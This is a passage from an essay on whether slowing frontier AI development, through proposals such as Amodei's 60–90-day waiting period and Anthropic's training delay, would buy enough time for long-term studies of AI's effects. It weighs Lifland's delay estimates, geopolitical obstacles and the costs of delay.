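A study can finish before a decision if it starts sooner, or if AI development slows so that the decision comes later. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies use the time to advance alignment.

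He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers would not have had the right systems to study. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

In the 48-month example, postponing the decision by a year moves the latest start from about month 11 to about month 23. Slower AI progress would reduce that gain. If the acceleration factor were 5 instead of 10, the compressible work would take 2.4 months instead of 1.2, so the gain would be 10.8 months instead of 12.

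Slower progress in the most advanced AI models would help only with decisions that depend on how capable AI is. It would not postpone an election or a date already written into law. Children would also keep using existing chatbots, so researchers would keep losing the chance to collect baseline data from children who have not used them.

The measures now under discussion would gain far less than a year. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, it has also delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees to alignment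 and security.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much calendar time these steps would gain. The figures are medians from a model with very uncertain results:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
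| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer waiting period generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Two months would hardly help a study with a two-year follow-up. It might help an uplift trial, since the laboratory work in the largest public trial took about three months. If researchers had already recruited volunteers, they could do much of the trial in a 90-day period. But Amodei's waiting period would restrict using a model for AI research, so a separate rule would be needed to delay its public release.

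Lifland considers the whole plan too small. He thinks making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it.

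Slowing down has other disadvantages. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay would lead to many deaths. Forethought adds that a longer wait for superintelligence might give people more years to engineer a pandemic with AI before anyone has AI good enough to prevent one.

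Governments may also refuse. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's conditions make agreement with China harder, since he wants to keep restricting its access to advanced chips while asking it to cooperate.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests some ways around this. A country with a large lead could slow down without falling behind, and might keep that lead by promising to share the benefits afterwards, though it would be hard to make such a promise believable. Mandatory safety tests could also slow development and be useful in themselves, but they might help countries that didn't require them.

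Even a successful slowdown in AI development would not automatically get long studies done. Amodei would use the time for better operations, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Someone would still have to recruit children for the long studies, pay survey staff and persuade schools to take part.

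For a single study, starting a year sooner gains as much time as postponing the decision by a year, and starting sooner requires no agreement between rival countries. A slowdown could still help projects that have already missed their latest start date. For the five-year study of medical training to finish in time, the decision would have to be postponed by about 25 months, slightly more than the most time Amodei hoped to gain.
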